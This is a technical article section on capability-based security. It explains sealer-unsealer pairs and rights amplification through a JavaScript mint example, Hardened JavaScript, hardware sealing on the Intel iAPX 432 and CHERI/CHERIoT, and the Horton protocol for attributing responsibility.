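The other usual implementation is a table that maps each box to its payload. Miller, in *Expressing Security Constraints Using Capabilities*, builds the table from a JavaScript WeakMap. A complete version needs only a few lines:

```
function makeBrandPair() {
  const payloads = new WeakMap();   // box -> payload

  function seal(payload) {
    const box = harden({});         // an empty object
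    payloads.set(box, payload);
    return box;
  }

  function unseal(box) {
    if (!payloads.has(box)) throw Error("not a box of this brand");
    return payloads.get(box);
  }

  return harden({ seal, unseal });
}
```

The box is an empty object used only for its identity. A forged box isn't in the table, and because looking it up runs none of its code, it can't cause a re-entrant call or delay the manager.

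A WeakMap also solves Rees's memory problem. Its keys are weak, so an entry does not keep its box alive. Once no program can reach the box, the garbage collector can delete the entry, and the payload too if nothing else refers to it.

This table resembles the private table of strong capabilities that doesn't count as amplification, but a WeakMap has no operation for listing its contents. Code that holds the map can get a payload only by presenting its box, so it has no standing permission over the other payloads. With an ordinary JavaScript Map, the same code could go through every entry.

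A forwarder that calls a genuine box can stand in for it in the shared-variable implementation but not in the table implementation, because the forwarder is a different object from the box. Brand matching in KeyKOS has the same problem with intermediate objects.

### Paying 30 from a purse of 100

The best-known use of the pattern is a mint from *Capability-based Financial Instruments* (2000), by Miller, Morningstar and Frantz. The authors wanted programmers to be able to write electronic contracts without inventing a new cryptographic protocol for each one. In their mint, money is a balance in an object called a purse, and sealing prevents people from creating money by writing purses of their own. Here is a JavaScript version of the design that dckc transcribed:

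```
function makeMint() {
  const { seal, unseal } = makeBrandPair();  // one brand per currency

  return function makePurse(balance) {       // can create money
    function decr(amount) {                  // can remove money
      if (!(amount > 0 && amount <= balance)) throw Error("bad amount");
      balance -= amount;
    }
    return harden({
      getBalance: () => balance,
      sprout: () => makePurse(0),            // a new, empty purse
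      getDecr: () => seal(decr),
      deposit(amount, source) {
        unseal(source.getDecr())(amount);    // take from source
        balance += amount;                   // add to this purse
      }
    });
  };
}
```

Alice's purse contains 100 and Bob's contains 20. Alice wants to pay Bob 30. Anyone who holds a purse can withdraw from it, so if she let Bob deposit the money straight from her purse, he could take all 100. Instead, she makes an empty purse, moves 30 into it and gives that purse to Bob.

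| Call | Alice's purse | Payment purse | Bob's purse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | 100 | none | 20 | 120 |
| payment = alice.sprout() | 100 | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| payment.deposit(30, alice) | 70 | 30 | 20 | 120 |
| bob.deposit(30, payment) | 70 | 0 | 50 | 120 |

When Bob calls bob.deposit(30, payment), his purse does the following:

1. It calls payment.getDecr() and gets a sealed box containing the payment purse's decr function.
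2. It opens the box with unseal.
3. It calls decr(30), which checks that the purse has at least 30 and reduces its balance to 0.
4. It adds 30 to its own balance.

Amplification happens when the purse opens the box. Bob can call getDecr but can't open the box it returns. The unsealer can open the box, but by itself it gives no access to any particular purse. Together, the box and the unsealer give Bob's purse the right to reduce one other purse's balance. In this design, only the deposit method uses the unsealer, and it adds to Bob's purse exactly the amount it removes from the other.

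dckc's Scala version requires the amount to be less than the balance, not less than or equal to it. That looks like a slip, since it would stop Bob from emptying the payment purse.

Now suppose Mallory gives Bob a fake purse whose getBalance function returns 1,000,000. Bob tries to deposit 30 from it. Mallory has to supply something when his purse calls getDecr:

- If she supplies an empty object or her own function, unseal reports an error.
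- If she starts her own mint and supplies a box from that, unseal reports an error because the brand is different.
- If she supplies a box from a real purse of hers, the deposit succeeds, but the 30 comes out of that purse.

She needs a function that accepts any amount and changes nothing, sealed with the mint's brand, and she can't make one without the sealer. In the failed attempts, the error stops deposit before it adds anything to Bob's balance, so the total remains 120. Bob only has to know that his own purse is genuine and wait for the deposit to succeed, so he doesn't have to trust the balance that the fake purse returns.

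The total stays constant because a successful deposit of *a* changes it by −*a* + *a* = 0, a failed deposit changes nothing, and sprout adds a balance of zero. Only calling makePurse with a positive amount increases the total. In a position paper on object-capability programs, Drossopoulou gives this as the main policy expected of a mint: only someone who holds the mint can break the conservation of its currency.

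The code must also handle a source purse that runs hostile code during a deposit. Suppose a programmer shortened the last two steps to `balance += withdraw(source, amount)`, where `withdraw` takes the money and returns the amount. JavaScript reads the old balance before it calls `withdraw`. Mallory has purses A, B and C containing 100, 0 and 10. She calls A's deposit method with an amount of 10 and a fake purse as the source. When A calls the fake purse's `getDecr`, that method moves A's 100 into B, then returns C's genuine box. A then withdraws 10 from C and adds it to the old balance of 100. The purses now contain 110, 100 and 0, so Mallory's total has risen from 110 to 210. The original code prevents this by reading and changing the balance only after all the outside code has finished.

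Goblins includes the same mint as an example. In Spritely Institute's *Simple Mint*, purses have the same four operations: reading the balance, sprouting a new purse, depositing, and getting the sealed function.

### Private fields

JavaScript classes offer a more compact form of amplification. A field whose name begins with # is accessible only to code written inside the class, but that code can use the field on any instance of the class:

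```
class Purse {
  #balance = 0;

  deposit(amount, source) {
    if (!(amount > 0 && amount <= source.#balance)) throw Error("bad amount");
    source.#balance -= amount;   // fails unless source is a Purse
    this.#balance += amount;
  }
}
```

A reference to Alice's purse doesn't let Bob's program change her balance directly. When the program passes that reference to `deposit`, the code in the purse class can change the balance. If the reference is to a fake purse, JavaScript throws an error because the fake doesn't have the private balance field. An auditor can find all the code that can change a balance directly by reading the class.

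That power can't be passed to another program, but an unsealer can. *Dynamic Sealing*, a page in the documentation of Terse Systems' Scala capability library, describes brands as "flexible private fields" for situations where ordinary access modifiers are unsuitable. For example, the modules of a mailbox manager could share an unsealer, but they couldn't use one another's private fields.

The scope of a private field also affects whether currencies can mix. If a programmer defines Purse once for a whole program, a purse's methods can access the private fields of purses from any mint. The Java-style purse in Drossopoulou's paper has a field identifying its mint, which the code can use to tell currencies apart. In JavaScript, a programmer can instead define the class inside makeMint, which gives each mint its own private field.

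Writing purses as classes in JavaScript creates another risk, because programs can normally reach a class from any of its instances. If the constructor accepts an opening balance, Bob can use a purse he holds to create one with a balance of his choice, as in `new purse.constructor(1000000)`. The private field still works correctly, but the programmer has accidentally given anyone who holds a purse the right to create money.

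Private fields also depart from the rule in Miller and Shapiro's object-capability model that one object can't directly access another's private state. Bob's purse changes the balance in Alice's purse without sending it a message. The rule still holds between purses and the rest of the program if the whole class counts as part of the base system. The mint with sealed functions satisfies the rule without this assumption, and it also works when a forwarder stands in front of a purse. The forwarder can pass on the getDecr request and return the real box, but it has no #balance field for the private-field version to use.

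### What hardening adds

The WeakMap version isn't safe in ordinary JavaScript if it shares its environment with hostile code. Programs there can replace the language's built-in functions, including the one that adds entries to a WeakMap:

```
const originalSet = WeakMap.prototype.set;
WeakMap.prototype.set = function (box, payload) {
  stolen.push(payload);                        // keep a copy
  return originalSet.call(this, box, payload); // then work as usual
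};
```

After Mallory runs this, every call to seal gives her the payload. She needs neither a box nor an unsealer, and the programs that use the seals detect no problem.

Hardened JavaScript prevents the replacement. It grew out of Secure EcmaScript (SES), which Miller and colleagues describe as an object-capability subset of JavaScript. A program in SES can use only an approved list of global variables. It can't reassign them, and every object reachable from them is read-only. Miller's *Secure Distributed Programming On EcmaScript 5 HTML5 Platforms* lists the setup steps, which include removing unapproved built-in objects, replacing the functions that turn text into running code with safe alternatives, and freezing the remaining built-in objects. The setup has to run before any untrusted code, because otherwise it could freeze Mallory's replacement in place.

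Freezing also matters for the objects a program creates. If Alice's purse were an ordinary JavaScript record, anyone who held it could replace its deposit function with one that sends her money elsewhere. The mint's calls to `harden` prevent this.

None of this corrects mistakes in the mint's own logic. The JavaScript version above, for example, never checks that an amount is a number. If Bob deposits the text "30" from the payment purse, JavaScript converts it to a number when comparing and subtracting, so the payment purse goes down to 0. But adding text to a number joins the two, so Bob's balance of 20 becomes "2030". dckc's Scala version prevents this by declaring amounts to be integers. In JavaScript, the mint should check every amount and opening balance with Nat, a function Miller and colleagues provide that accepts only non-negative whole numbers the language can represent exactly.

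Hardened JavaScript is now part of Endo, a system for distributed capability programs. In the 2026 discussion, Miller describes Endo as combining Hardened JavaScript with OCapN, a protocol for using capabilities on other machines. Goblins also uses OCapN. Agoric, a company that runs programs on a blockchain, builds on Endo.

### When half of the pair leaks

A leaked unsealer opens every box of its brand, whether the box was sealed before or after the leak. In an object-capability language, any program that holds the unsealer can pass it on, so one careless return statement may leak it. Whoever receives it still needs the boxes, but those are easy to get because sealing is meant to let people pass boxes to programs they hardly trust. If the mailbox manager's unsealer leaks to Fred, he can open the box he already uses to send mail and read Molly's messages.

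The damage from a leaked unsealer depends on what is in the boxes. With Rees's unsealer, a client could set an account to any balance. The mint seals only the power to take money out, so someone with its unsealer could destroy money in any purse whose box they held, but could not create any. A leaked sealer is worse for the mint, because Mallory could seal a function that does nothing, put it in a fake purse and deposit a million from it.

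A program can't revoke a leaked unsealer unless the program's author planned for it. Miller and Shapiro describe a forwarder called a caretaker, which its owner can later switch off. A manager that wants another program to open boxes can give it a caretaker for the unsealer instead of the unsealer itself. If the program leaks the caretaker, the manager can switch it off, and then nobody can open more boxes through it. Switching it off doesn't recover payloads already taken out.

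To protect those as well, the manager can seal a caretaker for each mailbox's segment instead of a direct capability. It then needs a private table again, to keep a way to switch off each caretaker, but this table only lets it cut off access to mailboxes, not open them.

The manager can also start a new brand and reseal its mailboxes. The old boxes remain unsafe, because they still contain working capabilities unless the manager sealed caretakers. The manager has no list of who holds the old boxes, so it must keep the old unsealer and exchange boxes as people bring them in.

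## Sealing in hardware from the Intel iAPX 432 to CHERI

Sealer-unsealer pairs work only if every program runs in a language that enforces them. Code written in C can read any memory its process can reach, including a variable that holds an unsealer. Some processors therefore enforce the protection themselves, whatever the programming language. Intel's iAPX 432, introduced in 1981, restored rights to weakened capabilities, much as Hydra's templates did. CHERI, a current design from SRI International and the University of Cambridge, seals and unseals pointers.

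### Type definitions on the iAPX 432

Intel's engineers set out in 1975 to build a system much like Hydra in silicon, according to *The Intel iAPX 432*, another chapter of the textbook on capability machines. The processor's capabilities, which Intel called access descriptors, were 32 bits long, with 24 bits to locate the object and the rest to hold rights such as read and write. Each object had a single descriptor in a table, which recorded the object's type and location in memory.

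A programmer who wanted to define a mailbox type needed two objects from the operating system. The type definition object represented the type and usually held capabilities for the manager's procedures. The type control object held a capability for the type definition, along with a set of rights, and let its holder create and amplify mailboxes. The manager used them as follows:

1. It ran the CREATE TYPED OBJECT instruction with its type control object. The processor allocated a segment and copied the capability for the type definition into the new object's descriptor, which marked the object as a mailbox.
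2. It set up the mailbox, removed the rights to read and write the segment from the capability, and gave the weakened capability to Sandy.
3. When Sandy later passed the capability back, the manager ran AMPLIFY RIGHTS on it, again with the type control object.
4. The processor compared the type definition in the mailbox's descriptor with the one in the control object. If they matched, it produced a capability with the control object's rights added. Otherwise it reported a fault.

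On the 432, if a caller's capability had the rights R and the control object specified N, the type manager got R ∪ N. Hydra's templates replaced R with N, and could also require certain rights before they worked. The 432's amplification instruction checked only the type, so the manager had to check the rights bits in the caller's capability to find out whether the caller was allowed to send. Callers also had no equivalent of Hydra's MDFYRTS, a right that amplification could not restore, because the 432's instruction added the control object's rights even if the caller had just removed them.

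With two objects, the manager could publish one of them, the type definition. Any program with a capability for an unfamiliar object could use the processor to retrieve the object's type definition, then call the manager's public procedures through it. Programs didn't have to search through managers, as they did with private tables. Unlike a capability for Hydra's TYPE object, a capability for the type definition didn't let its holder amplify rights.

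The type manager kept its control object in the private part of a module. Users got a capability for only the public part, but when they called a procedure there, the processor gave that procedure access to the whole module. The operating system's own type managers worked the same way and had no other special privileges.

### How much protection slowed the machine

Universities and customers had just over 100 iAPX 432 systems by 1983, which was very few for a microprocessor. According to the textbook chapter, this was partly due to premature marketing, and the first version had performance problems.

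With protection, reading one byte could take four memory references: one for the capability, two for tables that located the object, and one for the byte itself. Small caches on the chip avoided many of these. A procedure call took 300 microseconds on early prototypes, partly because the processor allocated memory for a new environment each time. Intel later had the operating system prepare environments in advance and made short-lived objects faster to allocate, which brought a call below 100 microseconds. Each call still got its own environment, so at least two-thirds of the original time came from how Intel had implemented calls rather than from protection.

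Robert Colwell studied in detail why the 432 was slow. Smith (2015), in a mailing list message titled *resurrecting the Intel iAPX-432 32-bit microprocessor*, summarizes Colwell's conclusion that the architecture caused relatively little of the slowdown compared with Intel's implementation choices. Some of those choices were unavoidable, given the chip sizes manufacturers could make in the late 1970s. The architecture also included features unrelated to protection. For example, it had no general-purpose registers, and a three-operand instruction could be from 10 to more than 300 bits long. Protection can therefore account for only part of the slowdown caused by the architecture.

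In an exchange on Clemson University's history page *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*, a reply on the study's behalf explains its purpose. Computer architects find it hard to isolate the effects of one decision because they never get to build the same design twice in different ways. Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* (2026) reports that a hobbyist built a computer around the 432's processor chips and ran a benchmark, which suggested that the 432 did not entirely deserve its reputation for slowness.

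*Instruction Sets and Beyond*, which Colwell also wrote with Hitchcock and colleagues, advised designers to concentrate on which level of a system should perform each function. The 432's hardware performed many functions, including scheduling, message passing and storage allocation. CHERI's hardware does much less. Its designers avoided new tables and wanted any instruction that doesn't access memory to finish in a single cycle where possible.

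### CHERI's sealed pointers

CHERI adds capabilities to conventional processor designs and uses them in place of pointers. *Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions* (Watson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the ninth version of the architecture. A CHERI capability contains an address, the bounds of the memory it covers, a set of permissions and an object type. On a machine with 64-bit addresses, this takes 128 bits. One further bit, the tag, shows whether the capability is valid. Programs can't write to the tag directly, and if a program overwrites any part of a capability in memory with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag.

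The object type field normally contains a value that means "unsealed". The CSeal instruction takes an ordinary capability and a sealing key, and returns a copy of the capability with the key's object type in that field. The key is also a capability, but its address stands for an object type instead of a place in memory. It must have permission to seal, and its bounds limit the types it can use. A program with a key for types 40 to 49 can therefore make a key for type 42 alone and give it to a mailbox library without calling the operating system.

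A program can copy a sealed capability, store it and pass it on. If it tries to read or write memory through the capability, or jump to it, the processor raises an exception. If it tries to change the address, bounds or permissions, the result has no tag and can't be used as a capability. Sealing doesn't hide the capability's own fields, so a client can still read the address of a mailbox, but it can't read the mailbox's contents without another capability for that memory.

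The CUnseal instruction unseals a capability for a program whose key has the same number and the permission to unseal. CHERI originally used one permission for both sealing and unsealing, but its designers split it in two after 2015, according to the CHERIoT project (2025), which develops a version of CHERI for small devices. One reason was to protect the tables of function pointers in C++ programs. If only the program that loads code can seal these tables but any program can unseal them, any program can check that a table is genuine. Morris called this arrangement a trademark. His access keys use the reverse arrangement, in which everyone can seal but the permission to unseal is private.

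### A library gets its pointer back

Suppose a mailbox library wants to give each client a pointer to a mailbox without letting the client use it. The library and the client run in separate compartments, which are parts of a program that can reach only the memory for which they hold capabilities. The library has a key for type 42 and a capability for the mailbox's segment:

```
key     = address 42, bounds 42 to 43, permissions {seal, unseal}
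segment = address 0x8000, length 256, permissions {load, store}

box     = CSeal(segment, key)     # object type is now 42
opened  = CUnseal(box, key)       # same as the original segment
```

1. The library seals the segment's capability and returns the box to Fred's program.
2. Fred's program stores the box. If a bug makes it write through the box, the processor stops it with an exception.
3. To send a message, Fred's program calls the library and passes it the box and the message.
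4. The library unseals the box. The processor checks that both capabilities are valid, that the box is sealed, that the key allows unsealing, and that the key's number matches the box's object type.
5. The library writes the message into the segment and advances the counter.
6. Before returning, it erases the unsealed capability from its registers and from any memory Fred's program can read.

If Mallory passes an ordinary pointer instead of a box, or a capability that a calendar library sealed with type 43, unsealing produces an invalid capability. The unsealing library can check the result's tag immediately and reject the call. If it doesn't, the processor raises an exception when the library first tries to use the result. As in KeyKOS, the library must still check separately whether Fred may do what he has asked.

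Unsealing the box is rights amplification. Watson and colleagues still describe CHERI as monotonic, meaning that programs can't derive capabilities with more rights than those they started with. They name two notable exceptions, processor exception handling and a way of calling sealed code, but don't include the unseal instruction. This fits the argument for counting a manager's power from the start, since the box already contained the right to use the segment.

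On CHERI, a program must unseal a capability explicitly, even when it has the key. *Cheri Seal*, a page of notes on the architecture, gives the designers' reason. Suppose the processor instead unsealed a capability automatically whenever a program with the right privilege used it. Fred could then ask the library to send a message to a mailbox he can read, but pass his sealed capability for Mailbox10 in place of a pointer to the message text. The library would read Molly's mail from Mailbox10 and deliver it to him. On CHERI, the library never unseals the message pointer, so its attempt to read the text causes an exception. The disadvantage of explicit unsealing is that the library must remember to erase its unsealed capabilities, whereas with automatic unsealing it would only have to give up its privilege before returning.

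### Invoking a matched pair

CHERI can also unseal capabilities as part of a call, with the CInvoke instruction. The library seals two capabilities with the same object type, one for the code of its send operation and one for the mailbox's data, and gives both to Fred's program. When Fred's program passes them to CInvoke, the processor checks that both are valid and sealed, that both may be invoked, and that their object types match. It then unseals them and jumps to the library's code in one indivisible step, so Fred's program never runs with the unsealed capabilities. The matching object types authorize the unsealing, so Fred's program doesn't need a key.

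This is the other exception to monotonicity. The thread gains rights, but only as it starts running the library's code.

The matching rule makes it hard to give different people different rights. Suppose Fred may send to Mailbox10, and may both send to and receive from Mailbox11. He needs sealed code capabilities for sending and receiving, and sealed data capabilities for both mailboxes. If they all have the same object type, the processor lets him combine any operation with any mailbox:

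{send, receive} × {Mailbox10, Mailbox11}

Fred could therefore receive from Mailbox10 and read Molly's messages. Watson and colleagues suggest sealing a capability for a small record instead of one for the mailbox. The record identifies the mailbox and lists what the capability's holder may do, and the library checks it at the start of each call. But Fred can no longer make a weaker version of his access for a colleague. He has to ask the library for a new record, or give the colleague a forwarding object that restricts the calls.

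### Sealed entry capabilities

A sealed entry capability, or sentry, is a single sealed code capability that works only as the target of a jump. When a program jumps to it, the processor unseals it and starts running the code at the exact address it holds. The code can then load other capabilities stored next to it, which the caller can't reach.

A library could use this to give each mailbox its own entry point and store the capability for the segment beside the code. This would follow Redell's design of one small protected program per mailbox. The design needs no amplification, but it makes operations that involve two mailboxes awkward.

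Any program that can run a piece of code can turn its capability for that code into a sentry without a sealing key, because this only gives up rights. The processor also turns return addresses into sentries, which prevents an attacker from altering them to make a program continue in the wrong place. Watson and colleagues warn that sentries don't provide enough protection for calls between programs that distrust each other. The caller and the called code still share the stack and registers, so other software has to clear or separate these.

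### Running out of object types

The object type field has to share the space inside a capability with other fields, so small processors can distinguish very few types. Watson and colleagues give the field's sizes for CHERI-RISC-V, the version of CHERI based on the open RISC-V instruction set. The CHERIoT project gives the sizes for its own design and for Morello, Arm's prototype.

| Design | Address size | Object type field | Possible values |
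|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI-RISC-V | 64 bits | 18 bits | 262,144 |
| Morello | 64 bits | 15 bits | 32,768 |
| CHERI-RISC-V | 32 bits | 4 bits | 16 |
| CHERIoT | 32 bits | 3 bits | 8 |

At least one value has to mean "unsealed". CHERIoT has seven left for sealing, and it interprets them separately for code and data, so each has seven types. But even simple devices usually have more than seven compartments, and some compartments need several types.

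Software can use one hardware type for many kinds of object if each object records its own kind. In 2017, CHERI researchers used this technique to let Java programs call untrusted code. They sealed every Java object with the same hardware type and identified its class by a pointer at the start of the object. They needed only two other hardware types, for references to fields and methods.

CHERIoT applies the same idea to all its software. Its name is short for Capability Hardware Extension to RISC-V for Internet of Things, and Amar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CHERIoT Architecture specification*, describe it as a way to protect small devices that run code in unsafe languages and are increasingly exposed to the internet. Each object sealed in software begins with a header containing a 32-bit type number. The program that wants to open the object needs a software key, which is a capability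 with the permission to unseal and a number too large for the three-bit field. It calls a small trusted routine, which does the following:

1. It unseals the object with a hardware key that only the routine holds.
2. It compares the type number in the header with the number in the caller's software key.
3. If they match, it returns a capability for the object without its header. Otherwise it returns null.

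A 32-bit number allows about four billion types, and CHERIoT uses only two hardware types to support them, one for objects created while the system runs and one for objects built into the software beforehand. The caller can't access the header, so it can't change an object's type. In OpenSecura's source code, the *token unseal* routine keeps its hardware key in the library's own code section. Like the domain tool in KeyKOS, this routine must be trustworthy, because an error in it could open objects of every type. Unlike hardware sealing, this method lets a program seal only a complete object, not a pointer into the middle of one, and limits each object to a single type.

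Software sealing also restores the ability to remove permissions from a sealed pointer, which sealed boxes usually lack. The header's position in memory leaves three spare bits in the pointer, which CHERIoT uses for permissions that programs can remove but not add. A mailbox manager could use one bit for sending and another for receiving. Sandy could then remove the right to receive before giving her handle to Fred, without asking the manager for a new one.

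### Handles without a table

Many CHERIoT compartments give their clients sealed pointers as handles for network connections, message queues and encrypted sessions. CHERIoT's *introducing sealed types* (2025) compares these handles with file descriptors, which a conventional kernel keeps in a table for each process. Managing such tables becomes one of the more complicated parts of a system once designers split the kernel into components.

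Without a table, a compartment has no standing access to all its clients' objects. The compartment that manages encrypted sessions, for example, unseals the session a client passes in and can't reach the others. If an attacker takes control of the code during that call, the other sessions remain safe. This protection depends on the compartment not saving unsealed pointers, and the CHERIoT project says many of its compartments have no writable global data to save them in.

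Revocation is also simpler than in Hydra. When a program frees an object, every handle to it stops working, including copies the owner doesn't know about. But the owner can't revoke only Fred's access this way, because freeing the object destroys it for everyone.

The operating system also uses sealing to limit what its own parts can do. When an interrupt stops a thread, a trusted component called the switcher saves the thread's registers and gives the scheduler a sealed capability for them. The scheduler chooses which thread should run next and returns that thread's sealed capability, but because the capabilities are sealed, it can't read any thread's data.

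### Checking sealed objects before deployment

CHERIoT's developers also use sealed objects as permissions for services. To allocate memory, a compartment must present a sealed object containing its quota, and to open a network connection, it must present one naming the permitted host and port. The service has the key, so it can read the object, while the calling compartment can only present it.

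A programmer can build these objects into the software image, and the audit report lists them with their contents. The company that assembles a device from several suppliers' code can then use a tool called CHERIoT Audit to check the report against its own rules. In one example from the CHERIoT project, a rule limits four compartments to a combined 16 KiB of allocated memory. Another allows a compartment to connect only to the company's own servers. The report also shows which compartments can call functions that disable interrupts.

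This nearly meets the requirement that an auditor can list who holds the second item, but only for authority fixed in advance. The CHERIoT documentation distinguishes static keys, which are part of the software image, from dynamic keys, which programs create as they run. A report compiled beforehand can't show who will receive a dynamic key or where programs will send their handles. For a complete answer, an integrator has to restrict important types to static keys and check that the code holding those keys never passes them on.

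### Current products and the RISC-V standard

Several CHERI processors are now available, at different stages of development. Morello remains a prototype. In November 2025, *CHERIoT 1.0 Specification Released* (Finney) announced a stable specification for CHERIoT and described two processor designs that implement it. Ibex is the simpler design, and Kudu can start two instructions at once. For larger systems, *Efficient linkage-based compartmentalization on CHERI* (Gao, Baldwin and colleagues) calls Codasip's X730 the first commercial RISC-V application core with CHERI. *Version history* (CTSRD-CHERI, 2025) reports that hundreds of C and C++ developers have worked on these and other CHERI platforms over five years.

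The proposed RISC-V standard reduces the role of sealing, at least on 32-bit processors. Codasip's *Lets make a standard for CHERI RISC V* (2024) describes a 32-bit format that replaces the earlier four-bit object type with a single bit showing whether a capability is sealed. Moore's (2024) summary of the new instructions includes one for making sentries, and Kurd still described sealing as a basic feature of CHERI capabilities in a 2025 talk on standardization. The single bit is enough for sentries, which need no type number, but it can't record whether a mailbox library or a calendar library sealed a pointer. A processor using this format therefore couldn't match a sealed pointer with its key. A later version could use some of the format's four reserved bits for types.

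If hardware provides only sentries, programmers could still build typed seals in software. Each box could be a sentry that fills a shared variable, as in E's pattern. But a forged box would be more dangerous on a processor than in E, because its code could also search the registers and stack for leftover secrets. Before every call to a box, the unsealer would need to clear its registers, switch to a separate stack and set a time limit.

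## The Horton protocol for attributing responsibility

A mailbox manager opens a sealed box for whoever presents it. If Fred gives copies of his box to ten colleagues and one of them floods the mailbox with junk, Sandy can't tell which one did it or stop that person without stopping the rest. Critics saw this as a fault of capability systems in general, because a capability determines what its holder may do but leaves no record of who did it. Miller, Donnelley and Karp (2007), in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, cited a 1987 report by Gligor and colleagues for this complaint. They considered it still unanswered and wrote that it had led some people to forgo the benefits of capabilities.

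Horton (Higher-Order Responsibility Tracking of Objects in Networks) places extra objects between programs whose owners distrust each other, so that each owner can log requests under a name. Neither the programs nor the underlying capability system has to change.

### Preventing harm and responding to it

Miller and colleagues distinguish proactive control, which prevents or limits harm in advance, from reactive control, which finds whoever is responsible and suspends their access. Access control lists suit reactive control because the system treats each program as acting for a user and can log that user's name. They are weak at proactive control because even a game of Solitaire runs with all its user's privileges. Capabilities are better at proactive control but weaker at reactive control.

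A wiki needs both kinds of control. Letting strangers edit a page is an acceptable risk if they can read the page's history but not change it, because someone can then undo any damage and suspend the vandal.

Some systems of the 1970s and 1980s allowed an action only if both a capability and an access control list permitted it. *Miller (2019) Architectures of Robust Openness*, authority-delegation-garden-patch's notes on a talk to builders of social networks, reports that Miller thought requiring both had the disadvantages of each once people combined programs. Horton instead builds its names out of capabilities.

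### Proxies, stubs and names

Suppose Carol runs a wiki and C is one of its pages. Bob runs a proofreading program, B. Alice's program, A, can use both, and it calls `b.proofread(c)` to have B correct the page. In an ordinary object-capability language, B would receive the same reference to C that A has, and Carol couldn't distinguish Bob's edits from Alice's.

In Horton, each of these parties is a principal, meaning someone whom others can hold responsible. Each principal has four kinds of object:

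| Object | Who may use it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The principal's own programs | Stands in for someone else's object and logs outgoing requests |
| Stub | The principal for whom its owner made it | Logs incoming requests under that principal's name and passes them to the real object |
| Who | Anyone | Names the principal and seals boxes for them |
| Be | The principal alone | Opens those boxes |

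A Who is a sealer, and its Be is the matching unsealer. Miller and colleagues compare them to a public encryption key and its private key. In Morris's terms, boxes sealed with a Who work like access keys, so Bob can't tell who sealed a box for him.

Before the call, Alice has a path to each of the other two. Horton has to create a path from Bob to Carol:

```
A → P1 → S1 → B     Alice uses Bob's program
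A → P2 → S2 → C     Alice uses Carol's page
B → P3 → S3 → C     Bob will use Carol's page
```

P1 and P2 are Alice's proxies, S1 is Bob's stub, and S2 is Carol's. Horton assumes that the existing paths attribute requests correctly and doesn't cover how people who have never met make their first connection.

### Alice introduces Bob to Carol

1. Alice's program calls `b.proofread(c)`. What it holds as b is really P1, and c is P2.
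2. P1 looks inside P2 and finds Carol's stub, S2, and Carol's Who.
3. P1 sends S2 an introduction request containing Bob's Who. In effect, Alice is asking Carol to make a stub for Bob.
4. Carol's S2 logs the introduction and makes S3, a new stub for the page that carries Bob's name.
5. S2 wraps S3 as a gift that only Bob can open, and returns the gift to P1.
6. P1 sends Bob's stub, S1, the proofread request with the gift and Carol's Who.
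7. S1 logs the request under Alice's name, unwraps the gift to get S3, and makes P3, a proxy that carries Carol's name.
8. S1 calls proofread on B and passes it P3 as the page.

When Bob's program edits the page, its request goes through P3 and S3. Bob logs it as a request to Carol, and Carol logs it as a request from Bob.

P1 uses rights amplification to get S2, the stub behind P2. In tvcutsem (2023), *Horton in JavaScript*, each principal keeps a private WeakMap from its proxies to their stubs. The code needs both the map and a proxy to get that proxy's stub. If P2 handed over S2 on request, Alice's own program could get it and bypass her logging.

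### Why the gift needs two seals

Sealing protects the gift while Alice holds it. Miller and colleagues explain the design by showing how Alice could cheat in simpler versions.

Without any wrapping, Alice would receive S3 itself. She could vandalize the page through it, and Carol's log would blame Bob.

Carol could seal S3 with Bob's Who, which would stop Alice from using it. But anyone can seal a box for Bob, so Alice could discard Carol's gift and substitute a stub of her own. Bob would label the stub with Carol's name and blame Carol when the page misbehaved.

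The full protocol therefore has Bob send a sealed box back to Carol. This is a compact JavaScript version:

```
function wrap(stub, whoBob, beCarol) {            // Carol runs this
  return whoBob.seal(returnBox => {               // only Bob can open the gift
    const accept = beCarol.unseal(returnBox);     // only Carol can open this box
    accept(stub);
  });
}

function unwrap(gift, whoCarol, beBob) {          // Bob runs this
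  let received = null;
  const provide = beBob.unseal(gift);
  provide(whoCarol.seal(stub => { received = stub; }));
  if (received === null) throw Error("no stub arrived");
  return received;
}
```

The gift now contains a function instead of the stub. Bob opens the gift and calls the function with a box that only Carol can open. The box contains a second function, which accepts a stub on Bob's behalf. If Alice substitutes her own gift, she can't open Bob's box, so she can't deliver a fake stub.

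Alice can still substitute a genuine stub. When Carol first gave her access to the page, Alice received a function that delivers S2. She can reseal this function for Bob, who will then get S2 instead of S3. S2 does come from Carol, but it carries Alice's name, so Carol will blame Alice for whatever Bob does with it.

Alice can get the same result more simply by giving Bob S2 directly. On their page of staged versions of the code, Miller and colleagues call this kind of substitution a feature because it lets Alice delegate authority while keeping full responsibility.

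Bob and Carol have fewer ways to deceive others. If Bob gives S3 to a friend, Carol blames Bob for what the friend does. If Carol delivers a faulty stub, Bob blames Carol. Either can write false entries in their own log, but doing so doesn't change anyone else's log.

### What each party has on record

tvcutsem's program prints the log entries for an introduction like this one. With the message names changed to fit the wiki, they are:

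| Log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alice's | I ask Bob to proofread, with one argument |
| Carol's | Alice asks me to meet Bob |
| Bob's | Alice asks me to proofread, with one argument |
| Bob's | I ask Carol to edit |
| Carol's | Bob asks me to edit |

Carol's log connects Bob's edit to Alice's introduction. If Bob later introduces Dave to the page, that request also goes to Carol's stub, so her log contains the chain from Alice to Bob to Dave. Miller and colleagues claimed in a May 2007 draft that Horton, unlike access control lists, makes the full chain of responsibility available. The claim holds for Carol's page as long as everyone shares access by introduction.

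These entries contain only each message's name and number of arguments. To find out what Bob changed, Carol would also have to log the arguments or keep a history of the page.

### Cutting off Bob

At first, Carol knows Bob only as a name that Alice supplied. "Bob" may be Alice under another name, so Carol should hold Alice responsible for his edits. Once Carol has independent evidence that Bob is someone else, she can hold Bob responsible. If he vandalizes the page, she shuts off S3 and her other stubs for him, while Alice keeps her access through S2.

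If the page is unreliable, Bob can also shut off his proxies for Carol's services and still accept requests from Alice.

Shutting off S3 doesn't affect Dave, because Carol's code connects his stub directly to the page. This is useful if Dave has done nothing wrong. But if he was working with Bob, Carol has to find the introduction in her log and shut off his stub separately.

In a September 2025 online discussion, Miller listed three parties that Horton can hold responsible: the caller, the party providing the service, and the introducer. He thought most people consider only the caller. The introducer matters most when new names are easy to create, as in Horton, where anyone can create a new Who. After Carol cuts off Bob, Alice can introduce him again as Barbara. Carol can't detect this from the new name, but she can see that Alice introduced both vandals, and can refuse further introductions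 from her.

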